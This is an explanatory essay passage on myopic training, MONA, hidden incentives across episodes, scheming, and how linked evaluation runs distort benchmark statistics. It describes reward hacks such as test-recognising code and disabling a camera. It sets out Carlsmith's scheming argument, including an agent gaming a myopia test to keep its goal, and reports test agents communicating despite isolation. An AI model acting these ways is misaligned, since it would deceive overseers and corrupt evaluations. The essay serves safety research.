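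MONA also can't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming environment, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The choice of step therefore matters as much as it did for γ, and each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. If a step is a day of unsupervised work, an agent could disable a sensor and exploit the gap within that step, and MONA would reward the combination.

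Developers can choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. MONA's version counts rewards for a set number of steps and ignores later ones, whereas a discount factor still gives them some weight. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made the hack more common, but agents with no approval or very noisy approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. A longer horizon was still safe when the agent had to move two or three boxes to block the camera. A developer who doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes can't calculate the safe limit.

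A shorter horizon doesn't guarantee safer behaviour either, since an agent can take the first step of a hack because that step happens to earn immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, which seems right, but the possibility rules out a general proof of safety.

Farquhar and colleagues also report an inconclusive fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't settle on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. The researchers don't recommend MONA for most current systems, where they think better monitoring is worth trying first. Their language model experiments covered only two-step episodes.

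### A button with a delayed penalty

Myopic training doesn't necessarily produce a myopic agent. Training determines which actions earn credit, but an agent is myopic only if it ignores later results when choosing its actions. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the difference with a button. Pressing it gives the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that presses it in each of 100 episodes gets 100 − 990 = −890 in total, while one that never presses gets 0. A myopic agent should press every time. An agent that discounts by a factor γ per episode should refrain if 10γ is greater than 1, which is true for any γ above 0.1.

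Not pressing the button would usually look sensible, but here it is the warning sign. The essay compares it with deception in training, where an agent gives up something now to gain more later. Without such a button, evaluators may be unable to tell an agent that cares about later episodes from one that doesn't, because the two can behave identically if nothing they do in one episode affects the next.

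Even an agent that cares only about the current episode might refrain. It may reason that the agent in the previous episode thinks as it does, so if it refrains, its predecessor probably did too and it has avoided the −10. Refraining is worthwhile if it raises the probability that the predecessor refrained by more than 10 percentage points. The agent only has to treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent did, without influencing the past.

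An agent's uncertainty about which episode it is in can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after episode 1,000. An agent that doesn't know its episode should refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is one of those later agents.

The agent might also have a different goal. An agent whose only goal is to leave the button alone satisfies that goal immediately, so it is myopic but still fails the test. Testing for myopia therefore can't replace testing what the agent is trying to do.

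### How incentives cross from one episode to the next

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training at γ = 0 really keeps later rewards out of an agent's behaviour. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
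| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. At γ = 0, each step is in effect its own episode, so the agent should always defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it has responded to a later reward that its training was supposed to hide.

Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method almost always passed. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several copies of an agent and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy's learning rule favours defection, but selection between copies favours cooperation, because a copy that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5. Larger populations and more frequent selection made failure more common.

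Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without any selection between copies, with the agent cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in those runs. The agent tends to repeat its last action, so it mostly receives a reward of 0 after repeated cooperation and −0.5 after repeated defection. It therefore estimates that cooperating is at least as good as defecting, even though defecting would earn 0.5 more at any given moment.

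The discount factor alone doesn't determine which consequences training rewards. A developer might train several agents at γ = 0 and keep the one whose users are most satisfied after a month. This selection would favour an agent that had made its users easier to please, although no update rewarded it for doing so.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of simple training, though cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with small populations and selection after every step. In a simulated news service, population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests more, and context swapping didn't work well there. Passing the prisoner's dilemma test doesn't show that a training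 method is safe elsewhere, though the test is useful for exposing flaws.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

An agent could also care about later episodes even if no reward had crossed the boundary between episodes. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. He argues that if good performance is an effective way to gain power, many different goals would motivate it. Whatever an agent wants to achieve next year, it first has to get through training without developers changing or discarding it.

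Shorter episodes don't remove this motive. A scheming agent and an honest one both earn a high reward in every episode, so training at γ = 0 doesn't select for the honest agent.

Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, such as one game or conversation, from the incentivized episode, the period whose results training pushes the agent to care about. In Krueger and colleagues' test, the intuitive episode is one step, but selection between copies of the agent makes the incentivized episode longer. Myopic training can shorten the incentivized episode if developers also control such selection, but it can't guarantee that the agent won't care about what happens after that episode ends.

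Carlsmith considers two ways such goals could arise. An agent might acquire them for reasons unrelated to gaming its training, or training might favour them because they give the agent a motive to score well. MONA might help with the second by removing the rewards for hacks that take many steps. But the overseer's approval also teaches the agent to take actions that look useful in the long run. The agent might learn to do what the overseer approves of, or it might learn to want the long-run result, and the MONA experiments don't distinguish between the two.

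Developers could include the button in training. An agent that doesn't press it would then earn 1 point less than one that does, so training would push it towards pressing. This should work on an agent that simply values later episodes, but a scheming agent that recognised the training would press the button and keep its goal.

### When test episodes are really separate

Two episodes are separate only if the reset restores everything that one run can change and another can reach. This is easy to arrange in a grid world but harder for agents that use tools.

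Saved memory is the most obvious link between sessions. Suppose an agent can use one turn to write notes that save five turns in its next session. If developers reward each session separately, training discourages the notes. If they reward the two sessions together, the agent learns to write them, and the incentivized episode covers both sessions. SCOPE, the method that writes guidelines from an agent's own logs, is designed to create such a link.

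Shared files can connect runs without anyone intending it. One agent may leave a finished solution in a common folder, or change a software package that later runs load. Simultaneous runs can affect each other in the same way. Live services are even harder to reset, because restoring the agent's computer doesn't delete a message it has posted or reopen an account it has closed.

During training, even a perfect reset leaves one link between episodes, because the reward from one episode changes the weights that the agent uses in the next. A scheming agent would care about exactly this link. Testing with fixed weights removes it, so evaluators can concentrate on links through memory, files and services.

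Separation can fail even when evaluators try to enforce it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 test agents had communicated with each other despite measures to isolate them.

### What leakage does to the statistics

Most error margins for benchmark scores assume that runs are independent. If runs influence each other, 1,000 of them can contain far less information than 1,000 separate ones. When runs fall into groups of m and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of runs is

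$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 runs with a success rate of 50% and a correlation of only 0.05.

| Runs that share information | Effective number of runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| Groups of 10 | 690 | 1.9 points |
| Groups of 100 | 168 | 3.9 points |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 11.3 points |

Correlation between runs is a bigger problem for safety tests that look for rare failures. If 3,000 runs produce no failures, evaluators can rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only if the runs are independent. Suppose instead that the runs form 30 independent groups of 100, and the runs in each group either all fail or all pass. Evaluators then have only 30 independent outcomes, and can rule out only failure rates above about 9.5% with the same confidence.

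Leakage can also bias the average. Suppose an agent working alone solves a task 20% of the time, but the agent in run 100 discovers a shortcut and shares it, and 90% of later runs succeed. Over 1,000 runs, the measured success rate is 83%. This may be a fair estimate for a group of agents that share a workspace, but it is about four times the rate for an agent that starts fresh. More runs would increase the error, because a larger share of them would come after the discovery.

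Linked runs also distort calculations about repeated attempts. With a 20% success rate, five independent attempts produce at least one success 67% of the time. If all five succeed or fail together, the figure stays at 20%. A test with linked runs can therefore understate how often at least one of several separate agents would cause harm.

Evaluators can check for leakage by comparing early runs with late ones, since success or violation rates shouldn't drift if the agent and tasks stay the same. This comparison misses agents that exchange information from the start. To catch those, evaluators could repeat part of the test with one agent at a time on a newly built system and compare the results. If they can't separate the runs, they can treat each connected batch as one observation and run several batches. This gives wider but more accurate error margins.
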